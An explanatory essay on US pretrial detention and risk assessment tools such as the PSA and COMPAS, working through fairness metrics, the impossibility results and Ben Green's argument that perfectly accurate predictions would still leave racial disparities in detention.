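# Why accurate pretrial risk assessment does not remove racial disparities

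## How pretrial detention works and what risk assessment tools do

Pretrial detention means holding an arrested person in jail before any conviction. *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026), the federal government's regular count, reports that American local jails held 658,700 people in the middle of 2024. Of those, 450,700, or 68%, had not been convicted, up from 59% ten years earlier, though some were held for reasons other than a current charge. Jails recorded 7.9 million admissions over the year, and the average stay, for convicted and unconvicted people together, was 31 days. Black residents were in jail at nearly four times the rate of white residents (566 versus 149 per 100,000).

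To decide whom to detain before trial, courts must predict what defendants would do if released, and some have used statistics to help since the 1960s. A pretrial risk assessment tool scores a defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again if released. These tools spread quickly in the 2010s, and many of their backers expected better predictions to reduce both jail populations and the racial disparities within them. Critics such as the scholar Ben Green argue that the disparities would persist even if the tools made no errors, because oppression has made the predicted risks themselves unequal. Whether they are right depends partly on how courts decide to detain people and on what goes into a score.

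### From arrest to the first hearing

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. Officers book him at the jail, recording his identity and the charge, taking his fingerprints and looking up his record.

What happens next depends heavily on where he is. The Constitution sets outer limits and the states write the remaining rules, which has produced what the R Street Institute (2024), a Washington think tank, called a "vast patchwork" of bail laws. In some places he could be home within hours without seeing a judge. Many courts keep a bail schedule, which lists a sum of money for each offence, and a person who pays that sum can leave. Others let jail or pretrial staff release eligible people on the court's behalf, which is called delegated release authority.

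Otherwise he waits for his first appearance before a judge or magistrate. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, surveyed 91 jurisdictions for its *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) and found that almost 40% of the sparsely populated ones could not hold this hearing within 24 hours. Defence lawyers did not meet their clients before the hearing in 53% of counties, and they attended it in only 45%.

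Lawyers use "bail" for the whole process of releasing or holding a person before trial, although in everyday speech the word means money. A judge can release a defendant on his own recognizance, meaning on his promise to return to court. The judge can also set conditions for release, such as reporting to a pretrial officer, avoiding alcohol or wearing a GPS monitor. With money bail, the defendant or someone on his behalf must pay or pledge a sum that the court may keep if he fails to return. People who cannot raise the sum often turn to a bail bondsman, a business that guarantees it (a "surety bond") for a nonrefundable fee. Where the law allows, the judge can instead order detention, which the defendant cannot end by paying.

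Money bail can amount to detention, because a defendant who cannot afford it stays in jail just as he would under a detention order. The Bureau of Justice Statistics followed felony defendants in the country's 75 largest counties between 1990 and 2004 and found that about three in five were released before their cases ended. Surety bonds overtook release on recognizance as the most common form of release in 1998. Defendants on financial release were also more likely to make all their court dates. This is only limited evidence in favour of money bail, because judges choose who gets which kind of release, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the money from the effect of that choice.

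A few places have abolished money bail. Illinois did so through its Pretrial Fairness Act, which also narrowed the group of people judges may detain and raised the state's burden of proof (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025, *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*).

### Flight and danger

A person awaiting trial is legally presumed innocent, so the state may not punish him yet. American law recognises two other reasons to detain him. The older is flight, meaning that he may not return for trial. The other is danger, meaning that he may hurt someone or commit crimes while the case is pending. Detention because of danger is called preventive detention.

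The Bail Reform Act of 1984 made danger to others a consideration in federal bail decisions. A judge must order detention after a hearing if "no condition or combination of conditions" of release will reasonably assure both the defendant's return to court and the safety of other people. To detain a defendant as dangerous, the government must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges must weigh factors listed in the Act, including the seriousness of the charge, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's background.

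The U.S. Supreme Court heard the challenge to the law in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro in a 29-count indictment and described them as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. They offered wiretap evidence and two witnesses who would tie Salerno to murder conspiracies. The trial judge detained both men as dangerous. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that criminal law holds people accountable for what they have done, not for what they are expected to do.

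The Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion first distinguished punishment from regulation. He wrote that Congress meant to prevent crime by people on release, which is a legitimate regulatory aim. He found that the detention was not excessive for that aim because the Act confined it to serious charges, promised a prompt hearing, and kept detainees apart from convicts as far as practicable. He then noted that the state may confine other people for safety without a conviction, such as enemy aliens in wartime and mentally ill people who are dangerous. In response to the objection that nobody can foresee crime, the Court quoted an earlier case about juveniles, which said that "there is nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct." The majority also read the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive bail as not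 limiting the government to considering the risk of flight.

The ruling is narrower than people often assume. The two men challenged the Act on its face, so they had to show that it would be invalid in all circumstances, and they failed. Rehnquist relied throughout on the Act's safeguards, and wrote that liberty is the norm and detention without trial "the carefully limited exception." A state that detains people more freely than the Act did therefore cannot assume that the ruling covers its practice.

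Justice Marshall's dissent in United States v. Salerno includes a hypothetical that bears directly on risk scores. If Congress plausibly found that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime and that much of it happens at night, he argued, the majority's reasoning would treat a dusk-to-dawn curfew for everyone without a job as mere regulation. He also noted that by the time the Court ruled, Salerno had received a 100-year sentence in another trial. Cafaro, supposedly too dangerous for any conditions of release, had become a government informant and was out on a $1 million personal bond with the prosecutors' consent.

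Federal release rates fell significantly after 1984. The Bail Reform Act of that year created a presumption that defendants facing certain charges should stay in jail. In Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024), Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp found that defendants under the presumption were no more likely than others to miss court or to be arrested again, for violence or anything else. Officers' recommendations and judges' decisions nonetheless followed the presumption. Advocates of risk assessment object to rules like this one, which detain people by charge and track risk badly.

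Detained defendants can lose their jobs, housing and even parental rights, as Bechtel and her co-authors note in the same issue. They also cite many studies in which detained defendants were more likely than released ones to be convicted and received longer sentences. Plea bargaining is one likely reason, since people who can go home by pleading guilty have a strong motive to do so. Some of those studies also link detention to more crime afterwards. Many detained people are never convicted. In *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, a study of San Francisco, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) put the share of California felony arrestees who go to jail without being found guilty at close to a third. San Francisco County alone spent more than $3.2 million over 2014 and 2015 on jailing people whom prosecutors never charged or whose cases collapsed.

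### How a tool turns a record into a score

The first pretrial instrument dates from the early 1960s, when the Vera Institute in New York tried to build a scale to predict whether defendants would show up in court. As the Connecticut Sentencing Commission (2019) describes the method, developers take a large file of past cases and look for correlations between outcomes, such as a missed hearing or a new arrest, and facts about the person, such as age, charge and prior convictions. They keep the facts that predict best, give each a weight, and add up the weights that apply to each new defendant. The file can show these outcomes only for people whom a judge released, since people in jail have no chance to miss court or be arrested again on the street.

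The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one such tool. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, the philanthropy that developed it, reported in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that its researchers had analysed 1.5 million cases from some 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine factors that best predicted three outcomes. (The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* puts the number of cases at about 750,000.) The nine factors do not include race, ethnicity or geography, and staff can fill them all in from the record, without an interview.

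"Failure to appear" means that a person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest during pretrial release, including one where the police issue a citation or summons and let the person go. "New violent criminal arrest" means such an arrest for a violent offence. The foundation's 2016 document used "activity" instead of "arrest" in the names of the last two outcomes, but the tool's current guides use "arrest". "Arrest" is accurate because the tool has no information about crimes that never led to an arrest, or about whether an arrested person did anything wrong.

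The scoring is simple enough to do on paper. Here are the points for the 21-year-old shoplifter, using the tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which now promotes the tool. A dash marks a factor that isn't used in the score for that outcome.

| Factor | His case | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
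| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction | One misdemeanour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court, past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court, earlier | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
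| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The tool converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where a higher number means greater risk. It turns the third into a violence flag, which appears at four points or more. The shoplifter scores 5 on the scale for new arrests. A man of 40 is arrested for the same theft. He once went to prison for a violent felony, but he has no pending charge and has never missed court. His 4 points for a new arrest convert to a 3, and he scores 2 for failure to appear. Like the shoplifter, he gets no violence flag. The older man scores lower for a new arrest because youth and recent trouble with the courts predict a new arrest better than an old conviction does, even for a serious crime.

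The largest item in the new-arrest score is a pending charge, an accusation that no court has yet decided, which adds 3 points. Earlier dealings with police and courts account for 11 of the 13 possible points in that score, with age supplying the other 2, and for all 7 points in the failure-to-appear score. A person's scores therefore depend largely on how often the authorities have arrested, charged and convicted them before, and anything that makes those events more common in one group than in another will raise that group's average score.

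### What a judge does with the score

The PSA's scores are turned into a release recommendation by a separate policy, the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches combinations of scores to kinds of release. Local officials must write this matrix before a court starts using the tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes the matrix as local work, so the same new-arrest score of 5 might lead to close supervision in one county and lighter conditions in the next. The pretrial office sends the scores and the recommendation to the judge, who weighs them with everything else in the case and may ignore them.

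Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also requires assessors to calculate the scores by computer, report the three results separately, and show the judge the person's answer on every factor. The ban on hand calculation is meant to prevent human error, but staff can still enter the wrong facts. Faddoul and his co-authors mention a San Francisco case in which a wrong entry contributed to a low-risk assessment for a defendant who then committed a murder while on release.

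Many counties do not follow these instructions. In the Pretrial Justice Institute's 2019 survey, half of the counties used their tool to set money bail, and nearly three-quarters used it to decide between release and detention, which the institute considers a misuse. The institute thinks the scores should help judges choose the conditions of a person's release.

Other tools differ in their inputs and transparency. COMPAS, a commercial product, predicts recidivism from categories that include criminal history, substance use, family, employment and living situation, but its makers keep the specifics secret (R Street Institute, 2023). It became famous when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica article, called it biased against Black people. Federal courts have used their own tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), since 2011, and its use there is now nearly universal.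 According to Jimmy Pham, it considers education, employment, home ownership and citizenship as well as criminal history, and in 2014 officers completed only about half of the assessments before the judge had decided.

### Why courts adopted the tools, and how many have

Reformers in the 2010s objected to both money bail and the discretion judges had in deciding whom to detain. The Arnold foundation argued for the PSA on the grounds that nonviolent, low-risk people sat in jail because they could not pay bail, while high-risk people with cash were released. Without a tool, a judge decides which information matters and how much, often in minutes and without explaining how they weighed it, and many reformers thought racial bias entered at that point. Faddoul and colleagues cite research in which Black and Latino defendants fared worse than white ones even after the researchers controlled for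 legally relevant factors. A published formula that applies the same weights to everybody seemed to address both complaints. Proponents also argued, according to the Connecticut commission's summary, that the tools predict better than individual decision-makers, so courts could detain fewer people without reducing public safety.

Widgery (2018), in *Pretrial Release*, a survey of state legislation, counted 58 laws on risk assessment in 29 states between 2012 and 2018, and described the wider effort to change pretrial policy as largely bipartisan. California passed the most far-reaching law in 2018. It would have abolished cash bail and required every county to use a validated risk assessment tool, but voters rejected it in a referendum before it took effect.

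Estimates of how many places use a tool vary by survey. The Pretrial Justice Institute estimated that two in three counties used one in 2019, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) repeats a similar figure for the whole country. But the institute chose some of its 91 jurisdictions for convenience. *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*, by Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues, used a representative sample of counties with at least 25,000 people in the same year. It found that 48% had a tool and another 8% were planning or introducing one. This estimate is better, although the study counted a county as a user if any one official there reported use, and the answer for 17% of counties was "don't know." Among counties with more than 500,000 people, 72% had a tool or were working on one, compared with 49% of those with fewer than 100,000.

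The tools have kept spreading since. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with well over a hundred counties and cities, including Los Angeles, Dallas and Milwaukee. Most of New Mexico joined between 2021 and 2025, and three more counties, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota, are listed under 2026. In October 2026, the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* recommended that legislators require a validated assessment at the earliest bail decision and scrap offence-based bail schedules, but that a score never be the sole basis for detention.

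### Base rates, calibration and false positives

An invented example can introduce the few statistical terms used in arguments about race and risk scores. It has two groups of 100 defendants and a tool that labels each person high or low risk for a new arrest. It assumes we know who would be arrested again if the court released everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests among all 100 | 40 | 20 |
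| People labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| New arrests among them | 36 | 12 |
| People labelled low risk | 40 | 80 |
| New arrests among them | 4 | 8 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that would have the predicted outcome if released. Here it is 40% for group A and 20% for group B. Real courts cannot get base rates from a table like this one, because they never learn what the people they detained would have done if released.

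*Calibration* means that a given score carries the same chance of the outcome in every group. The invented tool is calibrated. Among people labelled high-risk, 60% would have a new arrest in both groups (36 of 60, and 12 of 20), and among those labelled low-risk, 10% would, so a judge can read each label the same way for everyone. Real tools need to be checked for calibration in each place they are used. The organisation Policy Research ran a three-year study of pretrial instruments and found that most of them predicted equally well across race and gender. However, one commonly used instrument failed to predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a population that earlier studies had left out. Equal predictive accuracy also does not guarantee calibration, because a tool can rank the members of each group equally well even if the same score carries a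 different chance of the outcome in each group.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people labeled high risk among those who would not have the outcome. In group A, 60 people would have no new arrest, and the tool labels 24 of them high risk, a rate of 40%. In group B, the figure is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The same calibrated tool therefore mislabels people who would have no new arrest four times as often in group A as in group B. It does this without using group membership, only because the base rates differ. If a judge detained everyone with the high-risk label, 60 people from group A and 20 from group B would go to jail, a ratio of three to one, although the underlying risk differs by two to one.

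## The argument from a perfectly accurate tool

In 2016 reporters found that a real tool wrongly labelled Black defendants in Florida high risk far more often than white ones, much as the invented tool in the last section did to group A. In the dispute that followed, researchers proved that no tool can meet both sides' definitions of fairness when base rates differ, unless it makes no mistakes. Ben Green asks whether racial disparities in detention would remain if a court had a perfectly accurate tool, and he concludes that they would.

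### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2014, police near Fort Lauderdale arrested Brisha Borden, who was 18, and a friend for burglary and petty theft. They had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, and dropped them when the child's mother came running. The summer before, police had arrested Vernon Prater, who was 41, for shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record. COMPAS, the commercial tool that Broward County used, scored Borden, who is Black, at 8 out of 10 for risk of future crime and Prater, who is white, at 3. Two years later, Angwin and colleagues reported, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

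Any tool that deals in probabilities will rank some pairs of people in the wrong order, so two cases prove little. The county's records provided better evidence. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. In a random sample of 400 matches, just under 4% were wrong. The reporters counted a person as a recidivist if he was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and they counted medium and high together as high risk.

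The *false negative rate* is the share of people later rearrested who had been labelled low risk. The *positive predictive value* is the share of people labelled high risk who are later rearrested.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled high risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
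| New arrest, labelled high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Positive predictive value** | **63%** | **59%** |

ProPublica called the tool biased because both kinds of error favoured white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low-risk.

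Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. It argued that the right test was calibration, because a judge at a first hearing has only the label to go on. COMPAS did well on that test, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labelled high risk had a new arrest. Chouldechova (2017) analysed the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and agreed that the scores were approximately calibrated.

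ProPublica's finding has held up fairly well. Some critics thought its score cutoff was too low, but the gap grew when the reporters counted only the top scores as high risk, and Chouldechova also found large differences at a higher cutoff. Among people with no new arrest, she found that Black defendants' odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and 1.7 times after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge. Those factors therefore explain only part of the gap. The reanalysis *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem. A mistake in applying the two-year cutoff had inflated the share of recidivists in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, and including too many recidivists does not alter the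 mix of scores within either group. But it does make the positive predictive values that Northpointe relied on in its defence too high.

### Why one tool cannot pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were describing consequences of a single fact. She did it with an equation that anyone can derive by counting people, given four quantities for a group of defendants:

- *p* is the base rate.
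- *PPV* is the positive predictive value.
- *FNR* is the false negative rate.
- *FPR* is the false positive rate.

Suppose the group has *N* members. Then *pN* of them would have a new arrest, and the tool labels all of these high risk except the share *FNR* that it misses. That leaves *pN* × (1 − *FNR*) people correctly labelled high risk. They make up the share *PPV* of everyone with that label, and the mistaken cases make up the rest, so for each correct label there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* mistaken ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, *pN* × (1 − *FNR*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would have no new arrest. *N* cancels, and the result is

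FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The first term, p/(1−p), is the odds of a new arrest in the group. If two groups have the same *PPV* and the same *FNR* but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by letting *PPV* or *FNR* differ between the groups.

ProPublica's table confirms this. The base rate in its data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. For Black defendants, the three terms are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which multiply to 23%. The difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, which multiplies the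 gap by another 1.4. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants narrows the gap somewhat.

Chouldechova calculated that if the high-risk label kept its meaning and the Black false positive rate came down to the white one, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested, compared with 28% in the table. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the label mean slightly different things for different groups, for instance by setting a separate "high risk" cutoff for each.

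Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that covers any probability score as well as high and low labels. They considered three requirements together: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who would have the outcome should get the same average score regardless of group, and so should people who would not.

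The proof takes a few lines. Write *x* for the average score of people who would not have a new arrest and *y* for the average score of people who would. Calibration means that the scores given to a group must add up to the number of its members who would have a new arrest: if ten people each score 0.3, three of them would. Averaged over the whole group, that gives

(1−p)x + py = p, or, rearranged, (1−p)x = p(1−y)

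The equation must hold for each group, with the same *x* and *y* but a different *p*, which is possible only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone who would have no new arrest then scores 0 and everyone who would have one scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the two base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions.

A tool can meet all three conditions only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's.

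Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that "you can't have it all". They distinguished several kinds of statistical fairness, showed that these conflict with one another and with accuracy, and left the people with a stake in the system to decide how much of one to give up for another. They set aside the exceptions, including perfect prediction, because real data almost never meet them. That is reasonable advice for someone building a tool in the near future, but it leaves unexamined whether perfect prediction would solve the problem.

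### What happens when the errors disappear

Imagine a court with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants. If the court released everyone, 30% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants would be arrested again. The court first uses an imperfect tool, then replaces it with one that makes no errors.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a new arrest if released | 300 | 200 |
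| **Imperfect tool:** labelled high risk | 300 | 200 |
| Of these, would have a new arrest | 180 | 120 |
| Of these, would have none | 120 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 10% |
| **Perfect tool:** labelled high risk | 300 | 200 |
| Of these, would have none | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the imperfect tool labels high risk would be arrested again, so it passes Northpointe's test. It fails ProPublica's test because it gives that label to 120 of the 700 Black defendants who would have no new arrest (17%), compared with 80 of the 800 such white defendants (10%). Chouldechova's equation gives the same two rates.

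The perfect tool passes both tests. In both groups, a high-risk label means a new arrest is certain, and there are no false positives or false negatives. The tool also meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. But it labels 300 Black defendants and 200 white defendants high risk, the same numbers as before. If the court detains everyone with the label, it jails Black defendants at 1.5 times the rate of white defendants under either tool. Switching to the perfect tool frees 200 people who would have had no new arrest and jails 200 others who would have had one, but each group's share of the people detained stays the same.

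The result looks a little neater in this example than it is, because the imperfect tool happens to label as many people high risk in each group as would have a new arrest. The tool is also calibrated only for the high-risk label. Among people it labels low risk, 17% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants would have a new arrest. If the low-risk label also meant the same thing for everyone, say a 10% chance, the tool would have to label 400 Black defendants and 200 white defendants high risk. Perfecting the tool would then reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.5. Greater accuracy can therefore narrow a disparity, but it can also create one. A lottery that jailed a quarter of the defendants at random would take 250 from each group, and replacing it with the perfect tool would raise the ratio from 1 to 1.5. Whatever the initial disparity, better prediction moves it towards the ratio of the base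 rates.

### Human bias and population inequity

Green first made this point in a short workshop paper, *"Fair" Risk Assessments* (2018). He argued that even perfectly accurate predictions would carry historical discrimination forward, because they would punish Black people for the circumstances that discrimination had put them in. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), he explained that much of the debate had missed this because people use the word "bias" for two different things, only one of which is a mistake.

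Green uses the term Human Bias for errors that arise when developers train a tool on data distorted by prejudiced or uneven decisions. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, for example, the data may overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, and the scores will repeat the overstatement. He uses Population Inequity for cases where the data are accurate and the groups really do differ because of what society has done to one of them. He mentions segregation, the war on drugs and underfunded schools among the causes. Better data and modelling can reduce Human Bias but not Population Inequity, because in the second case the predictions already match the facts.

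Green's perfect tool isolates Population Inequity. He stipulates that its data measure crime accurately, so that no Human Bias remains, and points out that it would still label a larger share of Black defendants high risk. His example challenges much of the writing on fair algorithms, which compares the errors a tool makes in different groups and so implies that a tool without errors would be unobjectionable.

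Green sees the same blind spot in American law. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, presented statistics showing that race affected who received death sentences in the state. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because he had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. In Green's terms, the Court considered only Human Bias. Green suggests that risk tools might make such statistics harder to dismiss, because the Court had attributed some of the variation to the discretion that criminal justice requires, and a formula is supposed to remove discretion. This seems optimistic, because a formula that leaves no room for discretion also leaves little room for the discriminatory purpose the Court required. Green expects little from the courts, and notes that the Wisconsin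 Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing after ProPublica had published its findings.

Green (2022) makes the argument most fully in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. He calls the defence of COMPAS the "fair contest response", using legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's term for a competition in which everyone faces the same standard and only their qualities at that moment count. Northpointe appealed to this idea when it called the gap in false positives "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ. Green compares this approach to a college that admits students strictly on grades and test scores. If Black children have had worse schools, an accurate and uniform standard will pass that disadvantage on to the next stage of their lives.

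The comparison illustrates well how a neutral rule can transmit an earlier wrong, but it fits the stakes less well. A college that relaxes its standard puts nobody in danger, while a court may release someone who goes on to commit a robbery. Many defenders of the tools would say that this difference decides the matter. Green's partial reply is that courts can respond to high risk in ways other than jail.

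Green has two objections to the fair contest. The first is that it treats risk as a natural feature of a person, when oppression has made it more common in one group. He calls this a *relational harm*, meaning that an oppressed group has more than its share of whatever quality the decision counts against people. The second is that it leaves out the consequences of the label. Someone labelled high risk is likely to be jailed, which damages their case and livelihood. He calls this a *structural harm*, meaning that policy penalises people who have that quality. Green grants that a perfect tool would help some people, such as low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might otherwise have stereotyped as dangerous, but he objects that it would also make the detention of all the others look like a neutral response to facts.

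Green also objects to the approach that Berk and colleagues recommend, which is to weigh the different fairness measures against each other. An openly higher cutoff for Black defendants would in many cases break the law against treating people differently by race. The approach also assumes that a court can only release or detain a defendant. Green argues that the choice between measures is so painful because the decision starts from unequal risk and can end in jail, and the people weighing the measures accept both as given.

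### The argument premise by premise

Green does not present his argument in numbered steps, but it breaks down into these:

1. A perfect tool labels as high risk exactly the people who would have a new arrest if released, so the share it labels in each group equals that group's base rate. *(Arithmetic)*
2. Black defendants in the United States have a higher base rate than white defendants, and would still have one if the records measured crime without bias. *(Empirical)*
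3. Courts detain people labelled high risk more often than other people. *(Empirical)*
4. A court that used a perfect tool would therefore detain a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. *(Follows from 1 to 3)*
5. The difference in base rates is the product of past and present oppression and does not reflect any inherent difference between the groups. *(Empirical, about causes)*
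6. Detention does serious harm to the person in jail. *(Empirical)*
7. It is unjust to do serious harm to people because of a condition that oppression has created. *(Moral)*
8. The disparity that a perfect tool would leave is therefore unjust, and reformers who aim only at accuracy will not remove it. *(Follows from 4 to 7)*

He also claims that a perfect tool would legitimise detention, which is a separate prediction about how people would react.

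Green predicts that a perfect tool would lead courts to detain more Black defendants only to the extent that they follow its scores. The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about base rates needs more care because the argument depends on what "perfect" means.

Real tools predict arrests. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would pick out everyone police would arrest, including people they would arrest only because they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. This version of the argument needs only a difference in arrest rates by race. Broward County had one, although ProPublica followed people for two years, longer than most cases stay open. The weakness of this version is that a defender of the tools can blame the disparity on measurement bias and promise to fix the data.

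Green means a tool that predicts *crime* perfectly. That answers the defender, but it commits Green to the harder-to-prove claim that Black defendants would reoffend at higher rates even if police caught everyone equally often. He makes this claim in a footnote to the 2022 article. The COMPAS data cannot show whether it is true. As Chouldechova notes, police in 2015 cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people with no new arrest had probably reoffended, and if police catch one group more often than another, comparisons between the groups may mislead. If the whole difference came from policing, a tool that predicted crime perfectly would label the same share of each group high-risk, and Green's conclusion about it would be false. His complaint about the tools courts actually use would then be stronger, because the difference in their scores would reflect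 policing rather than danger.

The moral premise is the most open to dispute among people who accept all the facts. Green writes that detention under a perfect tool would, in effect, punish Black communities for the conditions imposed on them. The premise above refers to harm instead of punishment because *Salerno* treats preventive detention as regulation. Someone can agree with the Court about the legal category and still think it wrong to make a person bear that harm.

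The argument is also hard to apply to individual defendants. Suppose that oppression explains the whole difference in the invented court, and that without it 20% of Black defendants would have a new arrest, the same as white defendants. About 100 of the 300 Black defendants in jail would then be there because of oppression and the other 200 would be there anyway, but nobody could tell which defendants were in which group. The argument therefore supports the claim that Black defendants as a group carry an unjust extra burden. A judge deciding one man's case needs a further reason to apply that claim to him, and Green, who writes mainly about communities, says little about this step.

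### Disparities in risk, in scores and in detention

"Racial disparity" can mean three things. A disparity in risk is a difference between racial groups in how many people would be arrested again if released. A disparity in scores is a difference in the scores a tool gives them, and a disparity in detention is a difference in how many the court jails. In the invented court, the three can change separately. The imperfect tool in this table is the one whose two labels are both calibrated.

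| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 points |
| **Scores:** high risk, imperfect tool | 40% | 20% | 2 | 20 points |
| **Scores:** high risk, perfect tool | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 points |
| **Detention:** all those the perfect tool labels | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 points |
| **Detention:** half of them | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 5 points |
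| **Detention:** none of them | 0% | 0% | – | 0 points |

A better tool changes defendants' scores and may change who is detained, but it does not change their risk. That risk depends on things like whether a person has work and housing, whether anyone reminds him of his court date, and how closely police watch his street. A tool that only measures risk uses records shaped by these conditions but does not change them. Green's 2018 paper gives an example. Some courts began texting defendants before their hearings, which lowered the risk of missed hearings, and more defendants appeared. But tools built on older cases kept predicting missed hearings at the old rate. Researchers call these "zombie predictions".

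A tool can affect risk through the decisions courts base on it. Green cites research finding that detention prevents crime in the short run but causes enough later offending to cancel out that benefit. If so, a court that jails Black defendants more often because their risk is higher may raise that risk further by the time of their next arrest, which would widen the disparity in risk.

Calibrated scores in a group must average out to its base rate, so two groups with different base rates must have different average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. Detention rates, however, also depend on policy. A court that detained only half of the people labelled high risk would leave the ratio of detention rates at 1.5 but cut the gap from 10 points to 5, and 150 fewer Black defendants would be in jail. Green's relational harm is the disparity in risk, and his structural harm is the effect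 of detention on people at high risk. The reforms he proposes therefore address the causes of risk and the response to it, rather than the accuracy of the scores.

### Which test does the perfect tool fail?

Green changed his mind about one part of the argument, which affects what he can claim for it. In 2020 he matched the two sides of the COMPAS dispute to two ideas of equality. He took calibration to express *formal equality*, which means treating similar people alike, because people with the same risk get the same score. He took equal error rates to express *substantive equality*, which means that groups should end up with similar outcomes, even if that requires taking account of their different circumstances. He wrote at the time that the impossibility theorem shows mathematically that, in an unequal society, decisions based on formal equality are bound to produce substantive inequality.

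His own example undermines the claim that equal error rates amount to substantive equality. The perfect tool makes no errors, so its error rates are equal, and by that claim it would achieve substantive equality. Yet he says in the same paper that the tool would reinforce discrimination.

Green corrects the problem in his 2022 article, where he uses the perfect tool to show that equal error rates, which he now calls "separation", do nothing to prevent the injustice of accurate predictions. He borrows the term "bias preserving" from other scholars for any test that a perfect tool always passes. Such a test uses existing conditions as its baseline, so it cannot detect disparities that those conditions produce. Calibration and equal error rates are both bias preserving.

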